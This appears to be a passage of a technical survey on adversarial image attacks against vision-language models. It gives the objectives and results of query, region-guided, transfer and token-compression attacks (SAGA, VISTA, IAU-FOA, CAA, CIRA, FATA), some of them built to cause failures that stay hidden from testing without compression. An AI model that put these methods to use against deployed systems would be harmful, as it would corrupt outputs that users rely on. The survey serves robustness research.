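Attacking the queries offers no advantage when the attacker knows the questions, but it doesn't require knowing them, and one random question works almost as well as ten. With ten random questions, the attack took 387 seconds and 6.3 GB of memory, compared with 7,788 seconds and 32.6 GB for the final-answer attack on all 50 questions. With random questions, the query attack was stronger on all four versions of InstructBLIP and on two versions of BLIP-2, but weaker on two others.

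The attack again transferred better to the model with the same encoder. Images made on InstructBLIP reduced MiniGPT-4's caption score from 89.7 to between 12.9 and 18.0, but LLaVA's only from 116.9 to between 79.9 and 86.5. One of these LLaVA results reappears in the VEAttack paper, which compares QAVA's 79.9 with VEAttack's 7.1. All five caption measures it reports for QAVA match those that Zhang and colleagues published for images made on InstructBLIP. QAVA was therefore transferred from another model, while VEAttack had access to LLaVA's encoder, so the comparison is not evidence that queries are a poor target.

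Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, used query outputs to make a model describe a chosen scene. They took a Q-Former from an early training stage, before its developers connected it to a language model, and optimised the image so that the Q-Former's query outputs matched the target text. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 87.4% of images on BLIP-2, compared with 74.5% for the best earlier method. On LLaVA, which has no Q-Former, it succeeded on 51.9%, compared with 49.5% for the best earlier method.

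This is some evidence that attacking the queries helps, mostly on models that have them. But the attack worked best when three quarters of the weight was on an ordinary loss on the encoder's overall embedding. Its most useful component was a loss on generating the target text, which is a richer signal than the similarity scores in the encoder-level attacks, so the gain may come from the text loss rather than from attacking the queries. Every method also had access to the target model's own vision encoder, which makes a transfer attack easier.

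Cao and colleagues also tried to change the answer to one question without affecting the answers to others. They pushed the few queries most similar to the target text towards that text and held the rest near their original values. On BLIP-2 this succeeded 83.3% of the time and left 85.2% of unrelated questions correct, compared with 81.7% and 60.9% for the best earlier method. The separate queries seem to give an attacker finer control than a single summary vector. However, JPEG compression cut the success rate to 22.2%. On GPT-4 the attack worked 16.6% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the best baseline.

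Neither query attack was compared with an equally well-optimised attack on the 256 image tokens that feed the queries, so it is unclear whether the queries are a weak point. Such an attack could do as well, because the queries have no other source of information about the picture. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that disturbing embeddings and attention together at 8/255 severely reduces BLIP-2's caption quality, which suggests that an attacker may not need to target the queries. As a defence, Zhang and colleagues propose adversarial training of the Q-Former alone, which would take little compute because it leaves out the language model, but they did not test it.

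## Perturbing only the regions that draw attention, and transfer to commercial models

The encoder attacks above change every pixel and differ in which tokens they target. An attacker can also keep the objective fixed and choose which parts of the image to change. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced SAGA, which starts with the regions that draw the most attention in another model. SAGA beat the earlier attacks on all fourteen models tested, including Gemini, GPT and Grok systems. But a version that chose its regions at random kept most of the gain, so attention probably isn't the main reason for SAGA's success.

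### How SAGA chooses and orders regions

SAGA is a targeted transfer attack. The attacker picks a caption, for example about giraffes in a zoo, and tries to make the target model describe an unrelated photograph that way. An open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, captions the original photograph. SAGA then averages the attention from the caption's content words to each image token to produce an attention map of the photograph.

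SAGA then runs in stages. It first picks a few regions from the most attended part of the image. In each later stage, it chooses from a larger share of the image tokens, until the last stage includes all of them, even those in low-attention areas.

At each step, the attacker crops a piece of the current region and changes only the pixels inside it. Let f_i and g_i be the image and text encoders of the i-th of S substitute CLIP models, and t the target caption. The objective is

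$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\cos\big(f_i(\text{crop}(x+\delta)),\,g_i(t)\big)$$

The encoders receive only the crop, so the noise has to make each piece of the picture resemble the caption on its own. The objective uses the substitutes' class tokens and does not specify any token in the target model.

### Why another model's attention might be a guide

Kwak and colleagues expected models that describe the same picture to be sensitive in similar places. To test whether attention indicates sensitivity, they used ten photographs and five target captions, changed 1,000 randomly placed regions by one gradient step each, and measured the effect on the attack's loss. Changing regions that drew more attention generally had a larger effect in most layers of the three open models they examined.

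This is weak support for transfer to commercial models, because the 1,000 measurements come from ten photographs and the loss measures similarity in the substitute encoders, not in a commercial model. In addition, some heavily attended image tokens are attention sinks in the background that contribute little to the answer, and SAGA has no step that separates them from tokens showing objects.

The reason for the ordering comes from softmax. Suppose that the attacked region H holds a share m_H of the attention on the image and loses an amount Δ. If the scores of all the other tokens stay the same, the average attention ā_R of any other region R rises by

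$$\bar a'_R-\bar a_R=\bar a_R\,\frac{\Delta}{1-m_H}$$

Regions that already had more attention gain more, so the attack moves to them next.

The measurements fit this only roughly. The most attended tenth of the image held about 39% of the attention and lost half of it. The formula then predicts a 32% rise everywhere else, but the next tenth gained 43% and the other four fifths about 27%. Because those four fifths are so large an area, they received about three quarters of the freed attention. Kwak and colleagues acknowledge that scores outside the attacked region also change, so the formula only motivates the order.

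### Results on fourteen models

The two strongest baselines, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, also change one crop at a time, but they choose their crops at random from the whole image. All three attacks used the same substitute models, number of steps and perturbation budget of 16/255. An attack counted as successful if a language model scored the similarity between the target's caption and the attacker's above 0.5.

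| Target | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 | 35 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 25 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 35 | 43 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 44 | 45 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35 | 36 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62 | 65 | 67 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 17 | 18 | 25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 42 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 40 | 43 | 56 |
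| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52 | 53 | 57 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 57 | 62 | 63 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 42 | 42 | 47 |

*Successful targeted attacks (%) on 1,000 images, from Kwak and colleagues.*

SAGA beats the better baseline by 6.6 points on average, with gains of 1 to 14 points on individual models. The smallest gains could be due to chance. AnyAttack and X-Transfer, two older attacks that don't use local crops, never exceeded 7%, so working on one piece of the image at a time seems to matter far more than using attention to choose the piece.

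SAGA's average change to the image is also about 15% smaller than M-Attack's, although all the attacks have the same limit per pixel. It therefore does more damage per unit of perturbation by either measure.

The absolute success rates depend heavily on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the same captions from Gemini 2.5 Flash, SAGA's success rate fell from 49% to 26%. SAGA still came first on all five models whose captions were rated again, though its lead on Llama 4 Maverick was under one percentage point.

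### How much of the gain comes from attention

Kwak and colleagues repeated the attack on two models with the same stages but different regions.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Better of M-Attack and FOA-Attack | 36 | 42 |
| Staged attack, low-attention regions | 46.2 | 43 |
| Staged attack, random regions | 47.2 | 45 |
| Staged attack, high-attention regions (SAGA) | 49 | 47 |

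*Successful targeted attacks (%), from Kwak and colleagues.*

On Gemini, SAGA keeps 11 of its 13-point gain over the best baseline when it perturbs random regions, and 10 when it perturbs the regions with the least attention. On Qwen, it keeps three of five points with random regions. Choosing regions by attention therefore adds about two points over choosing them at random, which is close to what chance could produce with 1,000 images. The test may understate the value of attention, because the later stages cover so much of the image that the regions in the three versions probably overlap. Still, a defender who cleaned only the high-attention regions would leave many other regions open to attack.

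The order matters more on some models. Using the same high-attention regions in random order reduced average success on four models from 49% to 41%, slightly below the averages for M-Attack and FOA-Attack on the same models. But SAGA's order also runs from small regions to large ones, so the benefit may come from the regions' size.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither the choice nor the order of regions made much difference, yet every version of SAGA beat M-Attack by at least 10 points. One possible reason is that SAGA matches the image to a caption, while M-Attack was designed to match it to another image, as Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. If the baselines kept their image targets, scoring the results against captions would favour SAGA.

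The best evidence for attention is that taking the map from a layer where attention predicted sensitivity poorly lowered attack success by five percentage points on both Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-5 mini. Which model supplied the map mattered less. On Qwen3-VL-235B, maps from LLaVA-13B and the smaller Qwen model each gave 63% success. Updating the map during the attack raised average success from 47% to 48% and took four times as long.

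### Finding regions from the model's answers

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) dispute that a substitute model's attention is a good guide to where to perturb an image, because ten vision encoders focused on different parts of the same image. Their attack, VISTA, hides parts of the image and records how a model's answers change, using some prompts that ask for a neutral description and others that suggest the attacker's target. It then allows larger changes in the regions that affected the answers most.

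One version sends the target model 121 queries per image. The other queries Qwen3-VL instead and does not query the target while making the image.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96 | 81 | 9 |
| FOA-Attack | 92 | 84 | 20 |
| VISTA, regions from Qwen3-VL | 93 | 81 | 64 |
| VISTA, regions from the target | 97 | 85 | 70 |
| The same, without region guidance | 91 | 83 | 19 |

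*Successful targeted attacks (%) on 100 image pairs, counting similarity scores of 0.3 or more, from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy.*

Region guidance added 51 points on Claude but only 6 on GPT-5 and 2 on Gemini. Removing it even raised the share of Gemini's captions that matched at least two of the three target keywords, from 29% to 55%.

The Claude result would be the strongest evidence for choosing regions carefully, but it conflicts with other measurements. Jia and colleagues found that M-Attack succeeded on 42.5% of images against Claude Sonnet 4.6, under a stricter threshold and with ten times as many image pairs. M-Attack also succeeded more often on Claude than on Gemini 3.5 Flash (30.9%). The two studies used different substitute models, which might explain some of the discrepancy, but the large effect on Claude needs replication.

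In VISTA's experiments, regions found with Qwen3-VL worked almost as well as those found with the target model, which also weakens the case against using a substitute model to find regions. Models may therefore differ in their attention maps and still be sensitive in similar places.

### An X-shaped attack that ignores the image

An attack confined to arbitrary pixels should fail if targeting high-attention regions is essential. *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) changes only the pixels on two crossing diagonal lines, which make up 1.04% of a 384-by-384-pixel image and stay in the same place whatever the picture shows. Its objective pushes CLIP's image embedding towards texts about a false category and away from texts about the true one.

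The attack reduced the accuracy of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open version of CLIP, from 97% to 30%. In transfer tests, the consistency score that GPT-4 assigned to LLaVA-1.5's captions fell from 78.6 to 46.4, although a second GPT judge agreed only moderately with GPT-4's caption scores.

The X covers few pixels, but it isn't a small perturbation. It could change each pixel value by up to a quarter of its full range, four times SAGA's limit. Its mean squared error is about the same as that of noise of 5/255 over the whole image.

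Hu and colleagues also compared the X with an equal number of pixels chosen for each image by the size of their loss gradient, keeping all other settings equal. The chosen pixels made OpenCLIP predict the false category on 94.4% of images, compared with 83.4% for the X. Choosing locations by gradient therefore helps an attacker who has the gradients, but a fixed shape achieves most of the effect. Moving the centre of the X or changing its angle made little difference, while adding pixels strengthened the attack considerably.

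Choosing pixels no longer gave an advantage in transfer to other models. Neither version made BLIP-2 mention the false category in any of 214 captions, and both rarely made LLaVA-1.6 give the intended wrong answers.

These results show that an attack doesn't need to follow attention, but they don't prove that sparsity makes it work. Hu and colleagues didn't compare the X with pixels chosen by attention, or with optimised noise of equal size spread over the whole image. Sparsity can't explain SAGA's success, because SAGA eventually attacks the whole image.

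### Whole-image attacks with full access

An attacker with the model's weights can do without regions altogether. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* calls its method the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack. Despite the paper's title, its objective doesn't use attention weights. It maximises the probability of an exact reply y_1 to y_l to a question q:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\prod_{i=1}^{l}P\big(y_i\mid x+\delta,\,q,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}\big)$$

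The probability of each word depends on the words before it, which makes a chosen text harder to optimise for than a single class label. Ordinary projected gradient descent failed, so *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* replaced the clipping step with a smooth function that keeps every pixel within the budget. The attack produced the chosen text in about 90% of cases on LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL. With a budget of only 4/255, it also made these models refuse at least 88% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% before the attack.

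This is much finer control than SAGA offers, since SAGA counts as successful if the reply has roughly the right subject. But this attack transfers poorly between architectures, and longer replies are harder to force. Its success rate can't be compared with SAGA's because full access gives it a large advantage.

The "weakest link" in Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, is the whole vision encoder, not a particular token or region. They attacked only the encoder, so their results can't show that it is weaker than the projector or the language model. The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models they tested. With a perturbation budget of about 13/255, the attack made at least 93% of descriptions wrong. It was much less successful at steering the description towards a chosen image, with success rates from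 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision to 41% on Granite-Vision.

### Commercial models of 2025 and 2026

The caption-sink attack by Wang and colleagues had only small effects on two commercial models, and encoder attacks transferred best to models with the same encoder. Several newer attacks transfer much better, and they don't use attention to choose regions. They search for noise that works on all of a set of different substitute encoders.

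Jia and colleagues' IAU-FOA is the strongest recent example. It pulls the image's overall embedding towards that of a target image, then clusters the image tokens and matches these clusters to the target's, giving less weight to those without a good match. The attack also varies brightness and colour balance during optimisation so that the noise doesn't depend on how one encoder responds to those changes. In August 2026, they tested it on five recent commercial models.

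| Target | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5 | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6 | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |

*Successful targeted attacks (%) on 1,000 image pairs at 16/255, from Jia and colleagues.*

SAGA succeeded on only 12% of images against GPT-5.6 Luna. The comparison with IAU-FOA isn't fair to SAGA, because IAU-FOA used five substitute models instead of three and a different judge. But it shows that strong transfer doesn't require attention-guided regions. Running SAGA's schedule with IAU-FOA's substitutes and objective would show whether those regions improve transfer.

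*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also improved transfer by changing the objective. Its attack had a success rate 12.3 points higher than M-Attack-v2's on Claude Opus 4.6.

Newer models are sometimes harder to fool. The attack in *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which alters both an image and its text, succeeded 69% of the time on GPT-4.1 nano and 33% on GPT-5 nano. SAGA's success rate declined similarly from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Luna, but IAU-FOA's success on Luna suggests that some of this resistance is specific to the attack.

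Success rates can also be high because loose matches count as successes. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) required a similarity score of 0.8 for success, and its attack succeeded on 54.3% of images against GPT-4o, 17.7% against GPT-5.4, and 25% to 31% against Gemini and Claude models.

Simple image processing offers limited protection. In a smaller test on six commercial models, JPEG compression reduced IAU-FOA's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and DISCO, a learned method for removing adversarial noise, reduced it to 58.7%. SAGA's average success rate on four models fell to 24% under DPS, a defense that uses how the model perceives partial images. When Kwak and colleagues optimised the noise to survive random image transformations, the attack's success rate under DPS rose to 37%.

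## Visual token compression as a point of failure

SAGA and similar attacks change how a model represents parts of an image. When a model discards most of its image tokens to save computation, an attacker can instead change which tokens it keeps. The remaining tokens are an aggregation point by design, because all later layers depend on them. Attacks on the selection step can make a model fail only when compression is on, so testing the full model does not reveal the problem. The best of these attacks are far more selective than diffuse attacks, but they usually do less damage overall.

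### How a compressor chooses tokens

The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, and most of those tokens come from images. LongVA, for example, turns a 128-frame video into more than 18,000 image tokens (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*). Compression methods rely on the fact that neighbouring parts of an image often look alike and that most questions concern only a small part of it. Many need no retraining. They score each image token's importance, usually from attention, and keep the highest-scoring ones.

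FastV does this inside the language model, after the second layer. With α_ij for the attention from text token i to image token j, and R for a set of reference text tokens, the score is

$$s_j=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\alpha_{ij}$$

FastV scores image tokens using only the last text token as its reference. Given N image tokens and a fraction r to keep, it keeps the ⌈rN⌉ highest-scoring tokens and removes the rest from all later layers. For LLaVA-1.5, r = 0.2 leaves 116 of the 576 image tokens.

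VisionZip works earlier, on the output of the vision encoder, and does not use the question. It keeps the image tokens to which the class token attends most and merges the others into a few averaged tokens. To compress an image to 64 tokens, it keeps 54 unchanged and adds 10 merged ones. The class token matters even in LLaVA, because its attention determines which image tokens the language model receives.

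Among other compressors, VisPruner chooses half of the tokens it keeps by attention and the other half for how much they differ from one another. PruMerge merges similar tokens into the highest-ranked ones and adds one weighted average of the rest. PDrop and SparseVLM prune in several steps inside the language model.

On clean images, compression reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 84.6% accuracy on POPE for LLaVA-1.5 with all its visual tokens, 83.5% when VisionZip kept 128 tokens, and 73.0% when it kept 32. On TextVQA, which tests reading, accuracy fell from 60.3% with all tokens to 51.6% with 128 and 45.1% with 32.

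### How a small change removes the decisive token

Suppose that an image has five tokens, the compressor keeps two, and the question is whether the car has to stop.

| Image token | Score, clean image | Score, altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Stop sign | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Sky | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Road | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Tree | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The compressor keeps the car and the stop sign from the clean image, but the car and the sky from the altered one. Without compression, the sign's share of the attention falls by only about 5% and later layers can still attend to it, but with compression they can't.

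Swapping the last token kept with the first one dropped usually means closing only a tiny gap in a real image, because 576 tokens have an average share of 0.17% each. Getting an object dropped can be harder, because it often covers several tokens, and the most relevant ones may rank far above the cutoff. The attacker then has to reorder much of the ranking.

The selection step also makes attacks harder to optimise. A small change in a score either leaves the set of kept tokens unchanged or replaces a token, so selection provides no useful gradient. Attackers optimise the scores instead.

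### The Compression-Aware Attack

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether compression makes a model more sensitive to random noise. On POPE, noise lowered accuracy more when the compressor kept fewer tokens. They then ran the model on the noisy image but had the compressor choose tokens using the ranking from the clean image. This brought accuracy close to its level on clean images. The noise had left the tokens mostly usable, and the damage came from keeping the wrong ones.

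This is good evidence that the ranking is fragile, but that fragility explains a fairly small loss of accuracy. In the main tests with FastV, random noise lowered LLaVA's accuracy on POPE from 88.4% to 79.1%. The restoration test did not cover images from an optimised attack, and such an attack can also corrupt the content of the tokens that compression keeps.

Their Compression-Aware Attack (CAA) turns the ranking upside down. It changes only the squares of the image whose tokens have the lowest scores, so that the important content stays intact for the full model. Let L be the set of these low-ranked tokens, H the set of the highest-ranked ones, and ŝ the scores on the attacked image. The main part of the objective is

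$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;-\sum_{\ell\in L}\sum_{m\in H}\log\sigma\big(\hat s_\ell-\hat s_m\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows. The loss falls as each low-ranked token overtakes each high-ranked one. A similar term reverses the order within L, putting the least informative tokens first. When the attack only raised absolute scores instead of comparing tokens in pairs, the average drop in accuracy under compression was 17% rather than 67%.

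Two more terms support the ranking. One pushes the hidden states of the promoted tokens away from their original values, so they carry less information about the image. The other raises the match between the promoted tokens' keys and the text's queries. Like Attention-Fool's loss, this second term acts before softmax, so it avoids the flat part of the softmax curve. Removing it lowered the gap between full and compressed performance from 58 to 49 points, averaged over LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL.

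Zhang and colleagues define this gap as the share of clean accuracy that the full model keeps, minus the share that the compressed model keeps. With A for accuracy, it is

$$\text{gap}=\frac{A_{\text{full}}(x+\delta)}{A_{\text{full}}(x)}-\frac{A_{\text{comp}}(x+\delta)}{A_{\text{comp}}(x)}$$

Across three models, three benchmarks and three compressors, the average gap was 47.6%, compared with 2.4% for random noise alone. The 2.4% figure is widely quoted as the result for "baseline attacks", but an ordinary gradient attack on the model's answer, with the same per-pixel limit, is a much more informative baseline.

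| | Clean | Ordinary attack | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, LLaVA | 97.8 / 88.4 | 12.1 / 12.7 | 92.0 / 36.3 |
| POPE, Qwen2.5-VL | 95.5 / 82.0 | 14.7 / 16.6 | 87.5 / 6.1 |
| TextVQA, LLaVA | 88.2 / 74.3 | 13.1 / 19.6 | 73.5 / 21.6 |
| TextVQA, Qwen2.5-VL | 91.4 / 66.6 | 32.6 / 30.8 | 85.9 / 19.2 |
| MME, LLaVA | 87.1 / 83.6 | 47.1 / 46.5 | 80.7 / 48.2 |
| MME, Qwen2.5-VL | 90.9 / 74.5 | 20.5 / 32.7 | 84.9 / 25.7 |

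*Accuracy (%) of the full model / the model with FastV keeping 20% of image tokens, at 32/255, from Zhang and colleagues. MME is a broad test of perception and reasoning.*

The ordinary attack badly damages both versions of the model, so its gap is close to zero or negative. On the compressed models it does about as much damage as CAA, leaving an average accuracy of 27% across all nine combinations of model and benchmark with FastV, compared with 30% for CAA. CAA does this while changing only part of the image, which suggests that targeting the ranking does more damage per unit of total perturbation. However, the ordinary attack was at a disadvantage because its gradients came from the uncompressed model.

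The choice of questions also makes the damage look larger. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that the model answers differently without the image. If the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with the image, its answer without the image must therefore be wrong. A model that loses the relevant tokens will then fail almost every time, instead of guessing correctly about half the time, which explains how accuracy on POPE could fall to 6%.

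Harsher compression helps the attacker. For LLaVA on POPE, the gap grew from 29% when FastV kept half the tokens to 77% when it kept a tenth. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly where compression happens. An attack aimed at layer 8 still produced a 41% gap when FastV pruned after layer 2, compared with 70% for an attack aimed at the correct layer.

For models whose internals the attacker can't see, Zhang and colleagues put a frame around the image that supplies about 30% of the image tokens. The attacker sets the frame's pixels freely so that its tokens rank highly, and adds faint noise to the picture so that the picture's own tokens rank lower. When attacks were transferred between LLaVA, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL, the average gap was 30%. Without the noise, the frame lowered compressed accuracy by only 13%, compared with 45% for the full attack. Because the frame is plainly visible,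 the attack is closer to a large adversarial patch than to faint noise.

Removing suspicious regions before inference didn't help much. Deleting the highest-ranked regions raised accuracy on attacked images from 34% to 67%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 66%. Deleting the regions that a second model ranked least important worked no better than deleting regions at random.

### CAGE and the tokens that survive

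In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced CAGE, an attack meant to break compressed models whether or not the full model still works. They argue that earlier encoder attacks make compressed models look more robust than they are, because those attacks waste perturbation on tokens that the compressor will discard. CAGE concentrates on the tokens most likely to survive, without knowing which compressor the target uses or how many tokens it keeps.

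CAGE and CAA both attack the same aggregation point, but CAGE corrupts the content of the tokens that survive compression, while CAA mainly changes which tokens survive. In later tests by other researchers, CAGE caused far more errors than CAA, both with and without compression.

Some models, such as those with a Q-Former, have built-in compression. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found in *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* that projectors that compress image tokens are substantially more vulnerable than those that keep them all, even when the attacker knows little about the model's structure. A trained projector has no ranking to reverse, so this weakness must have a different cause from the one CAA exploits.

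### CIRA and failures that only compression causes

Average accuracy can hide the effect of compression on individual answers. If compression causes ten errors and corrects ten others, accuracy stays the same. Li and colleagues therefore test each attacked image with and without compression, and count only the failures that compression introduces.

They start with S_K, the inputs that the model answers correctly on the clean image both with all its tokens and with K tokens. Let c(x) be 1 if the full model is right about image x and 0 if it is wrong, and let c_K(x) be the same for the compressed model. An input in S_K is a compression-specific failure if

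$$c(x+\delta)=1\quad\text{and}\quad c_K(x+\delta)=0$$

The failure rate is the number of such inputs divided by the size of S_K.

Li and colleagues tested whether the choice of tokens causes these failures, using LLaVA-1.5 with VisionZip. They attacked images with VEAttack, Mei and colleagues' diffuse attack on the encoder's image tokens, until the model answered incorrectly with compression but still correctly without it. They then kept the attacked image fixed and replaced 7.5% of the tokens that VisionZip had kept individually with tokens it had dropped. With 64 tokens in total, this meant replacing four.

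Swapping tokens according to how strongly each one supported the right answer repaired 42.0% of the failures, compared with 17.4% for random swaps of the same size. Replacing random tokens with helpful ones repaired 33.4%, and replacing unhelpful tokens with random ones repaired 28.0%.

The number of tokens and the attacked image stayed the same, so the choice of tokens affects the answer. But choosing the swaps required knowing the correct answer, so no compressor could use them as a repair. The swaps also don't necessarily restore the clean ranking, since the most helpful tokens may not be the ones VisionZip would have kept from the clean image. More than half of the failures remained, perhaps because the attack had damaged the tokens' content or because four swaps were too few.

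Dropped tokens were also more useful when the attack had changed them less. Restoring helpful tokens raised the recovery rate by 20.5 points in the one-third of cases with the least change and by 10.3 points in the one-third with the most. The pattern was uneven across compression levels and is only a correlation, but it suggested a way to design an attack that leaves the full model working, by demoting important tokens without altering their content.

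Their attack, CIRA, does this using only the vision encoder. It scores the tokens by the attention they receive from the class token, as VisionZip does. Let s(x + δ) be the scores on the attacked image, and r(x) the ranks on the clean one, with 1 for the most important token. Apart from a few safeguards against division by zero, the objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\text{corr}\big(s(x+\delta),\,r(x)\big)-\lambda\sum_i w_i d_i$$

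The correlation is high when the tokens that used to rank lowest now have the highest scores. The distance d_i measures how far token i's hidden state has turned from its original direction, and the weight w_i is larger when compression would drop the token at more of the plausible levels. The first term therefore pushes compression to discard the tokens that carry the evidence, while the second preserves their content so the full model can still use it.

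Li and colleagues made one adversarial image per input, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and tested it on VisionZip, VisPruner, PruMerge and FastV, which kept between 32 and 192 visual tokens.

| Attack | Fails only after compression | Full model fails | Full model fails on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEAttack | 5.5 | 46.0 | 38.7 |
| CAGE | 5.9 | 50.2 | 39.5 |
| CAA | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| CIRA | 20.4 | 6.9 | 5.0 |

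*Failure rates (%) on LLaVA-1.5-7B, from Li and colleagues. The first two columns average POPE, TextVQA and MME.*

CIRA causes more than three times as many compression-specific failures as VEAttack or CAGE, but it rarely breaks the full model. On POPE, CIRA breaks the full model on only 5.0% of the inputs the model originally answered correctly, while the diffuse VEAttack breaks it on 38.7%. This makes CIRA much harder to notice in a test without compression, but not more destructive. Inputs that fail both with and without compression don't count as compression-specific failures, so a highly destructive attack can't score well on this measure.

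CIRA lowered ordinary accuracy moderately across LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, by an average of 9.6 points with compression and 5.4 points without it. The compression-specific failure rate on LLaVA rose from 12.0% when the compressor kept 192 tokens to 28.8% when it kept 32.

The ablation results fit the proposed mechanism. With VisionZip, removing the ranking term cut the rate of compression-specific failures from 18.2% to 3.7%. Removing the preservation term left that rate at 17.0% but raised the full model's failure rate from 6.9% to 23.1%.

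CIRA's advantage is less consistent on newer models. It was the strongest encoder-only attack on TextVQA for every compressor, but CAGE often caused more compression-specific failures on POPE and MME. With PruMerge on Qwen3-VL, for example, CAGE caused such failures in 13.1% of MME cases and CIRA in 6.5%. On TextVQA, one of CIRA's highest rates was 49.7%, on Qwen3-VL with VisionZip. Few developers would use that setup, though, because VisionZip alone cut accuracy on clean images from 88.6% to an average of 40.6%.

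### Why CAA does so badly in the CIRA tests

CAA causes compression-specific failures in only 3.2% of cases here, although Zhang and colleagues measured an average gap of 47.6%. It does no better than a version of CIRA without the ranking term, even though CAA has access to the language model and the question.

The difference in compressors can't be the main reason for the different results, because CAA's average is also about 3% on FastV, which prunes inside the language model, where CAA reverses the ranking. PDrop and SparseVLM also prune there. VisionZip, VisPruner and PruMerge choose tokens before the language model, so CAA affects their choices only indirectly. The number of tokens doesn't explain the results either. When FastV kept 128 of the 576 tokens, close to the 20% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, CAA still caused compression-specific failures in only 2.9% of cases on POPE.

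The most likely explanation is the perturbation budget. Li and colleagues ran CAA at 4/255, an eighth of the 32/255 in the original tests, and CAA can perturb only the least important squares. Zhang and colleagues also found that the gap shrank when they lowered the budget to 16/255.

Differences in the measures and the questions explain some of the remaining discrepancy. The gap compares two accuracies, each as a percentage of its clean value, while the failure rate counts individual answers, and only those that are correct in three other conditions. Li and colleagues also sampled POPE questions at random, so a model that has lost the relevant tokens can still guess right about half the time. Guessing could roughly halve the measured effect, but it couldn't reduce it from 50% to 3%.

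CAA sometimes succeeds even with a small perturbation budget. On Qwen3-VL with FastV, it caused compression-specific failures in 41.6% of TextVQA cases at 4/255. FastV had already lowered clean accuracy there from 88.6% to 40.4%, so the remaining correct answers may have been fragile enough for a weak perturbation to change them.

### The feature-aware token attack and its detector

Most of the researchers behind CIRA also published a very similar attack, FATA, in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, September 2026). FATA picks the 64 image tokens that receive the most attention from the class token on the clean image. It then lowers the attention to those tokens while keeping the direction of their hidden states close to the original. Unlike CIRA, it doesn't try to promote particular replacements.

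Yan and colleagues measured how often an answer that was still correct on the full model became wrong after compression. They tested four compressors on questions that LLaVA-1.5 answers correctly with the image but wrongly when a black square replaces it.

| Attack | Full-model accuracy kept | Surviving answers lost to compression | Errors with compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve hidden states only | 98.5 | 14.5 | – |
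| CAA | 89.8 | 15.7 | 24.7 |
| FATA | 96.3 | 22.1 | 30.4 |
| Lower attention only | 66.7 | 32.9 | 54.8 |
| CAGE | 36.6 | 43.1 | 75.6 |

*Percentages on LLaVA-1.5-7B at 2/255, from Yan and colleagues.*

FATA does better than CAA on both of its goals. But many of these answers are fragile even when attention isn't targeted. The version in the first row starts from random noise and is then optimized only to keep the important tokens' hidden states unchanged, yet compression still loses 14.5% of the surviving answers. Compared with this version, which is a useful stand-in for a random-noise control, FATA's targeting of attention adds about eight percentage points to the loss, and CAA adds about one.

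CAGE ranks first in this table but caused few compression-specific failures in the CIRA tests. The two papers use different denominators for their failure rates. Yan and colleagues count only answers that stay correct when the full model is attacked, whereas Li and colleagues also include answers that the attack has already made wrong. Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough common scale, on which CAGE scores about 16% and FATA about 21%.

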